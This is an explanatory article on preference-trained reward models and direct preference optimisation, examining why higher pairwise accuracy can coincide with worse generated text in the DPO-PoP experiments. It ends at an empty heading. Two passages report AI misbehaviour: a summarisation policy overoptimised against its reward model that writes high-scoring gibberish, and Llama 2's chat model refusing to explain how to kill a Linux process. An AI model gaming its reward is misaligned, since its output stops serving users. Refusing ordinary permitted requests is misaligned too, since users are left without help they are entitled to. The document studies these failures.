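# The trade-off between classification accuracy and generation quality in preference-trained reward models

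## Preference strength, reward models and the two kinds of performance

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses, then train a language model to write text that scores highly. They can judge the reward model by how many comparisons it gets right or by the quality of what the language model writes after training on it. These two measures can rank reward models differently, partly because some comparisons matter much more than others.

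Early OpenAI work on summarising Reddit posts has examples of both extremes of preference strength. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people rate summaries on a seven-point scale. Two of their models wrote nearly the same summary of a post by a woman asking how to stop her boyfriend neglecting his doctorate for a video game, and both summaries got 7 out of 7 on every measure. The team also printed samples from a policy that they had trained too hard against its reward model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in swearing. Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still carry the rough gist of the post, but hardly anyone would choose this one over the plain sentence that a human had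 written.

Each case can be turned into a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Choosing between the two video-game summaries is close to a coin toss, while the choice in the gymnastics pair is obvious. A reward model that matches the label on the video-game pair but scores the gibberish above the human sentence in the gymnastics pair has 50% accuracy, and so does a reward model with the opposite results. But only the first would train a language model to write gibberish.

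### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that has already learned the task by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning). To train a summarizer this way, Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from several models, paired them up, and paid labellers to pick the better one and mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. They released about 65,000 of these comparisons. They then trained the reward model, a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Finally, they trained the language model, now called the policy, with a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples summaries, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time,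 against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size.

Developers now use learned rewards alongside rewards that a program can compute. In the technical report for the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based checkers supply the reward for logic and code, and a reward model trained on preference pairs supplies it for tasks with no checkable answer.

A formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry (1952) connects comparisons to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers $y^+$:

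$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference enters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

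$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

The difference inside the sigmoid is the learned gap. The corresponding true gap, or preference strength, is how much better the preferred response really is. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the true gap equals $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the share of people who would choose $y^+$. The true gap is about 2.9 when 95% of people would choose $y^+$ and 0.2 when 55% would.

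But the training data rarely contain those shares. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that even when several people vote, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice. A 55–45 pair and a 95–5 pair then enter the loss in the same form. The reward model can learn the difference only indirectly, from how consistently the labels agree across many similar pairs.

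Policy training has its own objective. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model from which it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the texts the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy.

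This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses to the same prompt and divide one probability by the other. The reference policy's odds between them come out multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, with the learned gap in the exponent. So the policy depends on how large the learned gap is, while accuracy registers only whether it has the right sign.

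### The policy as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that solution around. If each reward function has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward function, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters:

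$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a policy whose log-ratio represents the same preferences.

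A DPO-trained policy is also a reward model, with the implicit reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Researchers can measure its accuracy on held-out pairs, as with any other reward model, by checking whether training multiplied the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. This check doesn't require the policy to generate anything. The policy can pass even if both responses became less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one fell by a larger factor. In that case, probability has moved to other responses, which the check doesn't measure.

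### Accuracy and generation quality

On $N$ held-out preference pairs, accuracy is the share on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Generation quality is how good the policy's own outputs are. The usual estimate is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's output to another's. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Generation quality can also be estimated by averaging the scores that a reference reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human judgement, gives the outputs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) calls accuracy "discriminative" performance and win rate "generative" performance.

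The win rate is also a count, so a narrow win weighs as much as a decisive one. The main difference is that accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while the win rate is measured on what the policy currently writes. One weakness of win rates is that judges may reward length. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their policies' preference score against the human summaries dropped by about 5%.

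Chittepu and colleagues define preference strength in a way that works across prompts. The preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D when $r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$, where $r$ is the true reward, even if the two pairs answer different prompts. Since nobody can observe the true reward, experiments use reference scores instead.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on several sets. It scored human-written summaries above copies with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time, and scored summaries that labellers had improved with small edits above the originals 82.8% of the time. On ordinary pairs of summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

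Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put reward models' usual peak accuracy on held-out data at 60–75%. If reward models already classify most lopsided pairs correctly, most of the remaining errors are probably among close pairs, and a developer who wants higher accuracy will find most of the available gains there.

### Why a preference may be weak

Labels on a pair can look weak, in the sense that repeated labelling would come out near 50–50, for three different reasons.

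The two responses may be about equally good, like the two video-game summaries. A reward model can then learn little from the pair, and ranking the responses in the wrong order does little harm.

Annotators may disagree, sometimes with conviction. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a bride who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered her worries broadly but attributed doubts to her that she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the broad summary and three chose the accurate one, a split that reflects a real question about what a summary is for.

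Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human preferences. Leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found that annotators chose opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the team read, the most frequent cause was how long and detailed an answer should be, and vague prompts were another common cause.

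Reward models mostly fail to capture how much annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned reward gap between two responses was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Even ties hardly lowered one strong public reward model's confidence. It gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% where most called a tie.

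The remaining possibility is a careless label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. Better instructions or a second look can remove the noise but not the disagreement, which the paper argues researchers should record.

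Only the first case is a weak preference in the strict sense, meaning that the true gap is small. When annotators disagree, the average gap across the population is small, but each person's gap may be large. A careless label doesn't change the true gap, and on a pair like the gymnastics one, it can train the reward model to score gibberish higher. When a dataset has only one label per pair, looking at a single pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

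Discarding low-confidence labels is not an obvious fix either. Stiennon and colleagues found that these labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better to keep than to drop. However, they measured this by the reward model's accuracy, not by the quality of the summaries a policy later wrote.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra use the term objective mismatch for the underlying problem, in which developers fit the reward model to one goal and use it for another. They took the term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then uses those predictions to carry out a task. Engineers train the predictor to be accurate, but they want it to lead to success at the task. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) use the same term differently, for the gap between a language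 model's original training to predict text and what its users want from it.

*The Alignment Ceiling*, a position paper by Lambert and Calandra, divides RLHF into three parts: the reward model, the policy and the evaluation of the finished system. Developers tune the reward model to agree with held-out comparisons, tune the policy to raise the reward, and then test the result on a different measure, such as a chat benchmark. They assume that a better score at each step leads to a better score at the next, but nobody has proved that it does. In a well-known example of what can go wrong, the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, as though the question were about killing a living thing. Examples like this show that something goes wrong between the parts, but they don't show which connection is at fault.

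Some of the mismatch appears only when training optimises too strongly for the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues saw this overoptimisation in the run that produced the gymnastics summary, where the learned reward kept rising after labellers began to like the summaries less. Chittepu and colleagues report a mismatch that is visible in the accuracy figures: a model can classify more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones, and its win rate can then fall.

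## The experiment that found the trade-off

Chittepu and colleagues found the trade-off while looking for a better way to set margin terms. A margin term is an amount the loss subtracts from the learned gap, so the model has to separate a pair by more before the loss becomes small. Researchers had already tried giving stronger preferences larger margins, but they often based the margins on numerical ratings, which people assign inconsistently. Two annotators can agree on which response is better while one rates them one point apart and the other four.

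Chittepu and colleagues propose an easier task, in which annotators compare two preference pairs and pick the one with the larger gap in quality between its responses. They call this judgment a preference over preferences (PoP). To support the idea, they cite research in which best-worst scaling, where people pick the best and worst of a few items, gave more reliable results than rating each item on a scale.

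These labels also contain information that ordinary comparisons lack. If we know only that someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether B is closer to A or to C. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for estimating preference strength from annotators' response times, cites Suppes and Winet's theorem that, under certain assumptions, the ordering of all differences in utility determines the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit. No real dataset contains the full ordering, but the theorem makes it plausible that labels without numbers could teach a model how large the gaps are.

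### The loss

Each training example in the team's method, DPO-PoP, contains a stronger preference pair $s$ and a weaker pair $w$, which may answer different prompts. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the learned gap that the policy's implicit reward gives a pair. Plain DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ on each pair. DPO-PoP subtracts the weaker pair's learned gap from the stronger pair's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,w)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\Delta_\theta(s) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}_{[0,M]}\big(\Delta_{\hat\theta}(w)\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

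If the policy currently separates the weaker pair by 1.5, the loss pushes it to separate the stronger pair by more than 1.5. The annotator only ranks the two pairs, and the 1.5 comes from the gap the policy has learned for the weaker pair.

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant. Without it, training could lower the loss just by reducing the learned gap on the weaker pair. Suppose the gap is 2 on the stronger pair and 1 on the weaker one, so the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Training could cut the loss to 0.05 without changing the stronger pair, by making the policy rank the weaker pair backwards with a gap of −1. With the stop-gradient, training can lower the loss only by increasing the gap on the stronger pair.

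Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss was still unstable and could explode, because nothing limited the size of the margins. They therefore clip each margin to lie between 0 and a maximum $M$, which they set to 10. When the policy ranks the weaker pair wrongly, the margin is negative, which would reduce the loss on the stronger pair. Clipping the margin to 0 turns the example into ordinary DPO. The upper limit is loose, since with their $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 10 corresponds to a difference of 100 between the two log-probability ratios.

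The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks a target policy, a copy whose parameters slowly follow those of the policy in training (a technique called Polyak averaging). Using this copy smooths out the margins, which would fluctuate from step to step if they were computed from the policy in training.

Because of the stop-gradient, each example trains the policy only on its stronger pair, while the weaker pair only supplies a margin. The choice of which pairs to compare therefore also determines which preferences the policy learns from.

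### Two ways of choosing the comparisons

The main experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and responses with quality scores from AI evaluators. Chittepu and colleagues treated the difference between a pair's two scores as its true gap, used these gaps to work out PoP labels without asking annotators, and then discarded the scores. The dataset's roughly 60,000 preferences could form about 1.8 billion comparisons. The team kept 120,000, or $k=2$ for each preference, and left out comparisons in which the two true gaps differed by less than one point.

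They built this set in two ways. Iterative sampling goes through the preferences one by one and matches each with $k$ weaker ones, so the policy trains on every preference equally often. Random sampling draws two preferences at random and labels which is stronger, so the policy trains mostly on strong preferences, and weak ones usually serve as the margin.

If we rank all the preferences by true gap and ignore the one-point rule for now, the weaker half supplies 50% of the training pairs under iterative sampling. Under random sampling it supplies 25% (½ × ½), because the policy trains on a pair from the weaker half only if both draws landed there. The difference is larger at the extremes. The weakest tenth supplies 10% of the training pairs under iterative sampling and 1% under random sampling, while the strongest tenth supplies 10% and 19%. Over 120,000 random comparisons, the policy trains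 about four times on each of the strongest preferences, twice on one in the middle and almost never on the weakest.

The margins under random and iterative sampling differ less than one might expect. Random sampling is equally likely to match a given stronger pair with any of the preferences below it. If iterative sampling also picks weaker partners at random, the pair has the same distribution of partners under both samplers, and only the number of times it appears changes.

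Under the one-point rule, however, a preference with a true gap below one point can never be the stronger pair, because its gap can't exceed another's by a full point. If the rule applied to both samplers, as the paper's description implies, neither policy trained directly on the preferences with the smallest gaps. The "weak" preferences that iterative sampling adds would mostly be modest ones, not near-ties.

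Iterative sampling would also make it harder to collect labels from real annotators. For a preference at the 5th percentile of strength, only one random partner in 20 is weaker, so finding two weaker partners would take about 40 questions. Random sampling needs one question per comparison.

### Results

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on UltraFeedback's demonstration data, and then trained it on the preferences with each variant of DPO, using six random seeds. There were four baselines:

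- plain DPO, with no margin
- DPO-margin-1, which gives every pair a margin of 1
- DPO-margin-gt, whose margin is the pair's true gap in UltraFeedback scores
- DPO-margin-gt-scaled, which has no margin inside the sigmoid and instead multiplies each pair's loss by its true gap, so that strong pairs count for more

The experiment measured accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs. To measure generation quality, it used UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback, to compare each policy's responses to the test prompts with plain DPO's.

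| Variant | Accuracy (%) | Pearson | Spearman | Win rate over plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 | 0.294 | 0.300 | – |
| DPO-margin-1 | 71.18 | 0.293 | 0.298 | 54.9 |
| DPO-margin-gt | 71.85 | 0.343 | 0.345 | 61.3 |
| DPO-margin-gt-scaled | 72.05 | 0.338 | 0.345 | 53.7 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97 | 0.245 | 0.366 | 57.8 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09 | 0.364 | 0.369 | 62.4 |

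Iterative sampling gave an accuracy of 79.97%, almost nine points above random sampling's 71.09%. But its policy beat plain DPO on only 57.8% of prompts, compared with 62.4% for random sampling, so choosing the more accurate method would have produced worse text.

The correlations compare learned gaps with true gaps. Spearman's correlation depends only on whether the gaps come in the right order, and the two samplers score nearly the same on it. Pearson's correlation also depends on whether the gaps have the right relative sizes, and iterative sampling had the lowest score of the six variants (0.245, against 0.364 for random sampling). For example, if three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and learned gaps of 1, 2 and 30, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is 0.88. Chittepu and colleagues interpret their result to mean that iterative sampling orders the preferences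 well, but its learned gaps have a nonlinear relation to the true ones.

They then broke accuracy down by true gap. Iterative sampling was more accurate than random sampling on test pairs with small gaps. Its accuracy dropped as they restricted the test set to pairs with larger and larger gaps, and random sampling did better on pairs with large gaps. To gain nine points overall with no gain on the larger-gap half of the test pairs, iterative sampling would need to gain about 18 points on the smaller-gap half, and more if it did worse than random sampling on the larger-gap half.

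The accuracy lead also disappeared on other data. On RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models, random sampling scored 78.9% overall, against 76.7% for iterative sampling and 75.5% for plain DPO. Iterative sampling had the best score of any variant on ordinary chat (87.7%) but the worst on reasoning (69.8%), where plain DPO scored 75.9%. It also came last on the Chat Hard category, with 59.6% against plain DPO's 64.5%. The Chat Hard result counts slightly against the idea that iterative sampling makes a model good at fine distinctions, but pairs in that category are often difficult because the worse response looks better on the surface, which is different from having a small true gap.

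AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's, ranked the two samplers in the same order as UltraRM. After a correction for length, random sampling won 14.2% of comparisons, iterative sampling 12.3% and plain DPO 11.7%. The spread across seeds was about one percentage point for random sampling and 0.7 points for the other two, so iterative sampling is barely distinguishable from plain DPO. Random sampling's answers were only slightly longer than plain DPO's (an average of 1,846 characters versus 1,800), so length probably does not explain its lead.

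Chittepu and colleagues also print some of the answers. One prompt contains an exasperated review of a knitting book and asks whether the review is favorable. Every policy answered no. UltraRM scored random sampling's full paragraph 5.1, iterative sampling's paragraph −0.6, and a correct one-sentence answer from DPO-margin-gt-scaled −2.3. On a request for street food in Austin, random sampling's cheerful list of ten vendors scored 5.7, and iterative sampling's list of eight scored 1.4. UltraRM can't check whether the vendors exist. The team describes random sampling's answers as slightly more coherent and informative. That seems fair, although two prompts are limited evidence.

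### A larger model and labels from an AI annotator

The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, for which the paper gives no error bars. Accuracy was 82% with iterative sampling, 71% with random sampling and 69% with plain DPO. The Pearson correlation was 0.218 for iterative sampling and 0.396 for random sampling. Against plain DPO, iterative sampling won 56% of the time and random sampling won 63%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 12.9% for iterative sampling, 14.6% for random sampling and 10.4% for plain DPO, so iterative sampling had a clearer advantage over plain DPO in the larger model.

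In another experiment, the PoP labels came from GPT-4.1-mini instead of score differences. The team prompted the model to pick the stronger of two preferences or call a tie, and gave it a worked example. In the example, a user asks for a short poem about dogs, and the rejected response is about cats. This preference is labeled as stronger than one between two correct answers to a question about whether dogs or cats have hands. To keep costs down, the team used only 5,000 preferences. They used only random sampling because its labels are easier to collect.

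The resulting policy had the same accuracy as plain DPO, 63%, and a slightly lower RewardBench score (73.5% against 73.9%). But UltraRM scored its answers higher than plain DPO's 65% of the time, and its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 12.4%, against 8.9% for plain DPO. DPO-margin-gt had a 58% win rate against plain DPO, despite a lower accuracy of 61%. The accuracy figures alone would have shown no benefit from either method.

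### Do weak preferences explain the difference?

Chittepu and colleagues hypothesise that iterative sampling leads to worse text because the reward model classifies weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones, and may overfit to weak preferences with noisy labels. They also derive a generalisation bound that favours random sampling because fewer of its pairs have small margins. The measurements support some parts of this explanation better than others.

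Iterative sampling beat plain DPO on both classification accuracy and win rate, so a developer switching from plain DPO would not have had to give up one to improve the other. Its generation quality was disappointing only compared with random sampling and DPO-margin-gt.

How often the policy trains on weak pairs can't fully explain the result either. Plain DPO and DPO-margin-gt also train on every preference equally often, so the weaker half supplies 50% of their pairs too. Neither came close to 80% accuracy. DPO-margin-gt's win rate of 61.3% was within the seed-to-seed spread of random sampling's 62.4%, so training on weak preferences as often as strong ones evidently doesn't ruin a policy's writing by itself.

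Extra weight on strong preferences also does not seem to be enough to improve generation quality. DPO-margin-gt-scaled weights each pair by its true gap, and its win rate against plain DPO was only 53.7%, the lowest of the five variants. If neglecting strong pairs were the main problem with plain DPO, this loss should have been one of the better variants. The variants with the highest UltraRM win rates have a margin inside the sigmoid that grows with preference strength, which suggests that the margins contributed more than the weighting. Random sampling combines margins and weighting.

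**Smaller datasets.** The team repeated the comparison with 7,500 preferences and varied $k$, the number of comparisons per preference.

| $k$ | Accuracy, iterative (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Win rate, iterative (%) | Win rate, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 55 | 57 |
| 2 | 67 | 66 | 68 | 71 |
| 4 | 65 | 66 | 77 | 77 |
| 8 | 64 | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| 16 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 |

The nine-point accuracy lead from the full dataset disappears. At $k=4$, both samplers reach a 77% win rate over plain DPO, and from there on iterative sampling is slightly less accurate. The choice of $k$ matters far more than the sampler. Going from $k=1$ to $k=4$ raises iterative sampling's win rate by 22 points and lowers its accuracy by two. Accuracy and generation quality therefore move in opposite directions here too, but this time as the policy trains longer on the same preferences.

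In the main experiment $k$ is 2, so DPO-PoP gets twice as many training examples as a baseline trained for one epoch, as the team notes. Both samplers get the same doubling, so it can't account for the difference between them, but it could account for some of their lead over the baselines. With $k=1$, DPO-PoP trains on exactly as many examples as the baselines do. It was still more accurate than they were (67%, against 64–65%), but DPO-margin-gt had a 60% win rate against plain DPO, higher than either sampler's.

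At $k=16$, each sampler produces 120,000 examples from 7,500 preferences, as many examples as in the main experiment but from an eighth of the preferences. Iterative sampling's accuracy is then 63%, slightly below plain DPO's 64%, and its win rate has fallen eight points from its peak, compared with five for random sampling. This looks like ordinary overfitting, somewhat worse for iterative sampling, as the hypothesis would predict. But here accuracy on held-out pairs falls, whereas in the main experiment iterative sampling's held-out accuracy was unusually high.

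That contrast is a problem for the idea that iterative sampling memorises noisy labels. A model that has memorised random errors in its training labels shouldn't do better on new pairs, since their errors are different. If iterative sampling gained about 18 points on weak test pairs, the labels on those pairs must follow some pattern that the policy learned. The pattern might be a small but real difference in quality, or a bias in the AI evaluators that scored UltraFeedback, such as a slight preference for a certain style of answer. Learning such a bias would help on UltraFeedback's own test set and could hurt elsewhere. The poor results on reasoning and Chat Hard would fit this second explanation, though they don't establish it.

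People's weak preferences do seem to be noisier than their strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared the same two responses in two separate sessions. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This result rests on only 75 repeated comparisons by people, whereas UltraFeedback's labels come from AI evaluators, which may consistently favour responses that no person would prefer.

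Chittepu and colleagues tested another kind of noise by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the PoP labels. Accuracy rose slightly for iterative sampling and fell slightly for random sampling, while win rates fell for both. The team suggests that noise acts as a regulariser that keeps iterative sampling from overfitting to weak preferences. If so, iterative sampling's win rate should also have risen, but it fell.

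A simpler account is that flips give weak preferences more training, because each flip makes the weaker pair the trained-on pair and turns the stronger one into the margin. Under the idealised sampling above, a 50% flip rate raises the weaker half's share of trained-on pairs from 50% to about 67% for iterative sampling. The trade-off predicts that more weak pairs will come with higher accuracy and a lower win rate.

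But the same arithmetic doesn't explain the results for random sampling. A 50% flip rate raises the weaker half's share from 25% to 50%, the same share that iterative sampling has without noise. Random sampling's accuracy fell slightly, when it should have risen towards 80% if that share produced the 80% accuracy. At this flip rate the labels also no longer contain any information about strength, so the margins are worse, but iterative sampling loses the same information and keeps its high accuracy. Something about the comparisons that iterative sampling selects, besides the number of weak pairs the policy trains on, seems to matter, but the published results don't identify it.

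UltraRM, the judge, is also a learned model, so some of its verdicts will be wrong. Random errors would pull every win rate towards 50% and make the policies look more alike than they are. If UltraRM picked the better response 70% of the time, a measured difference of 4.6 points between the samplers would mean a true difference of about 11.5. Systematic errors are more worrying. UltraRM may be biased against short answers, since it marked down a correct but brief one in the knitting example. It also comes from the same project as the training data, but if anything that would probably favor iterative sampling, whose policy matches UltraFeedback's labels best. Random sampling also produces better text according to AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge. The ranking of the two samplers on the full dataset therefore looks fairly solid, but the explanation for it looks much less certain.

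### What an isolating experiment would need

To test the hypothesis, an experiment would have to vary only how much the policy trains on weak preferences. It could use the examples that iterative sampling produces, rank each preference from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and multiply each example's loss by twice the rank of its stronger pair. On average, this reproduces random sampling's emphasis on strong preferences while keeping the same examples, margin partners and number of updates. Intermediate weightings would show whether accuracy and win rate move in opposite directions as the emphasis shifts, or whether the difference has another cause.

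It would also have to separate weak preferences from noisy ones. One policy could train on the original labels for weak pairs and another on fresh majority labels from many annotators, with the same pairs and weights. If noisy labels lower the quality of the text, the second policy should write better text. If mistakes on strong pairs lower it instead, clean labels on the weak pairs shouldn't help much, but some further training on strong pairs should.

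Chittepu and colleagues compared each sampler with plain DPO, so their win rates of 57.8% and 62.4% don't measure how often one sampler's answers would beat the other's. They tracked KL divergence from the reference policy during training. A fair comparison of the samplers would match the policies on this divergence, since a policy that has moved further from the reference may write differently for that reason alone. The judges should have no connection with the source of the training labels, and some should be human.

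Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to this in their evaluation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with margins based on annotators' strength ratings and compared it with a matched DPO baseline using two unrelated judges. The Skywork reward model scored their policy's answers higher than the baseline's 68.0% of the time on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, and the policy's answers were shorter on average. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. Their method also changes how the loss treats response length and uncertain prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to the margins alone. A test of the trade-off would combine this kind of evaluation with separate accuracy figures for weak and strong pairs, over several seeds and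 at each level of emphasis on weak preferences.

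## What a misranked pair costs the policy

Accuracy counts every misranked pair as one error, whatever its true gap. Suppose someone uses a reward model only to choose between two responses and keeps the one with the higher score. A mistake then costs them the true gap, because the response they keep is worse than the other by that amount. Averaging this cost over a test set gives the lost reward:

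$$\text{lost reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, e_i$$

where $g_i$ is the true gap of pair $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the model misranks the pair and 0 if it doesn't. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, traces the general idea to the economists Granger and Machina, who measured a forecast by how much utility people lose when they act on it instead of on perfect information.

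Take a test set of 60 weak pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and 40 strong pairs with a true gap of 5, and two reward models:

| | Weak pairs right | Strong pairs right | Accuracy | Lost on weak pairs | Lost on strong pairs | Lost reward per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 60 (60%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 74% | 12 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 51 of 60 (85%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 83% | 4.5 | 40 | 0.445 |

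Model B is nine percentage points more accurate than Model A, but someone who relied on it would lose twice as much reward, because misranking a strong pair loses ten times as much reward as misranking a weak one. B gets 15 more weak pairs right, which reduces the loss by 7.5 points of reward, but it gets six more strong pairs wrong, which increases the loss by 30.

We can also express lost reward as a weighted accuracy, in which each pair counts in proportion to its gap. The gaps in this test set add up to 230. The pairs that Model A ranks correctly account for 90% of that total, and those that Model B ranks correctly account for 81%.

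Accuracy and lost reward rank the two models differently only when the models' errors are distributed differently between weak and strong pairs. Lost reward per pair equals the average gap times the error rate, plus the covariance between gap and error. If errors were unrelated to gap size, A would lose 0.60 per pair and B 0.39, so B, the more accurate model, would also lose less reward. A loses much less than 0.60 because most of its errors are on weak pairs, while B's errors fall on strong pairs slightly more often than they would by chance.

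So a gain in accuracy on weak pairs doesn't always lead to a net loss of reward. In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment, iterative sampling was about nine points more accurate overall than random sampling. Suppose the strong half of the test pairs had gaps four times as large as the weak half. Iterative sampling would then lose more reward than random sampling only if it were more than six points less accurate on the strong half. If the gaps were ten times as large, that threshold would fall to two points.

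### When the better response is uncertain

Choosing the response that is more likely to be better can also be a mistake. For example, a polished answer to a medical question might have a 60% chance of being better than a plain one by 0.5, and a 40% chance of containing an error that makes it worse by 5. A reward model trained for accuracy should favour the polished answer, because that choice is right 60% of the time. But choosing it over the plain answer lowers the expected reward by 1.7 (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.7). Under Gans's formula for errors with unequal consequences, the plain answer is the better choice whenever its chance of being better exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or about 9%.

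Gans nevertheless argues against building such costs into training by default. Training with cost weights would lead to the same decisions as applying the costs afterwards if it changed nothing else, but developers also use regularisation, which pulls predictions towards the middle, and the weights can change which distinctions a model learns. If a model gives two different cases nearly the same score, no later rule can separate them. He therefore recommends learning calibrated probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards, unless users would struggle to apply them. In RLHF, the policy trains directly on the scores, so following this advice would require an added step to estimate the cost of misranking each pair.

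### How gap size changes the policy

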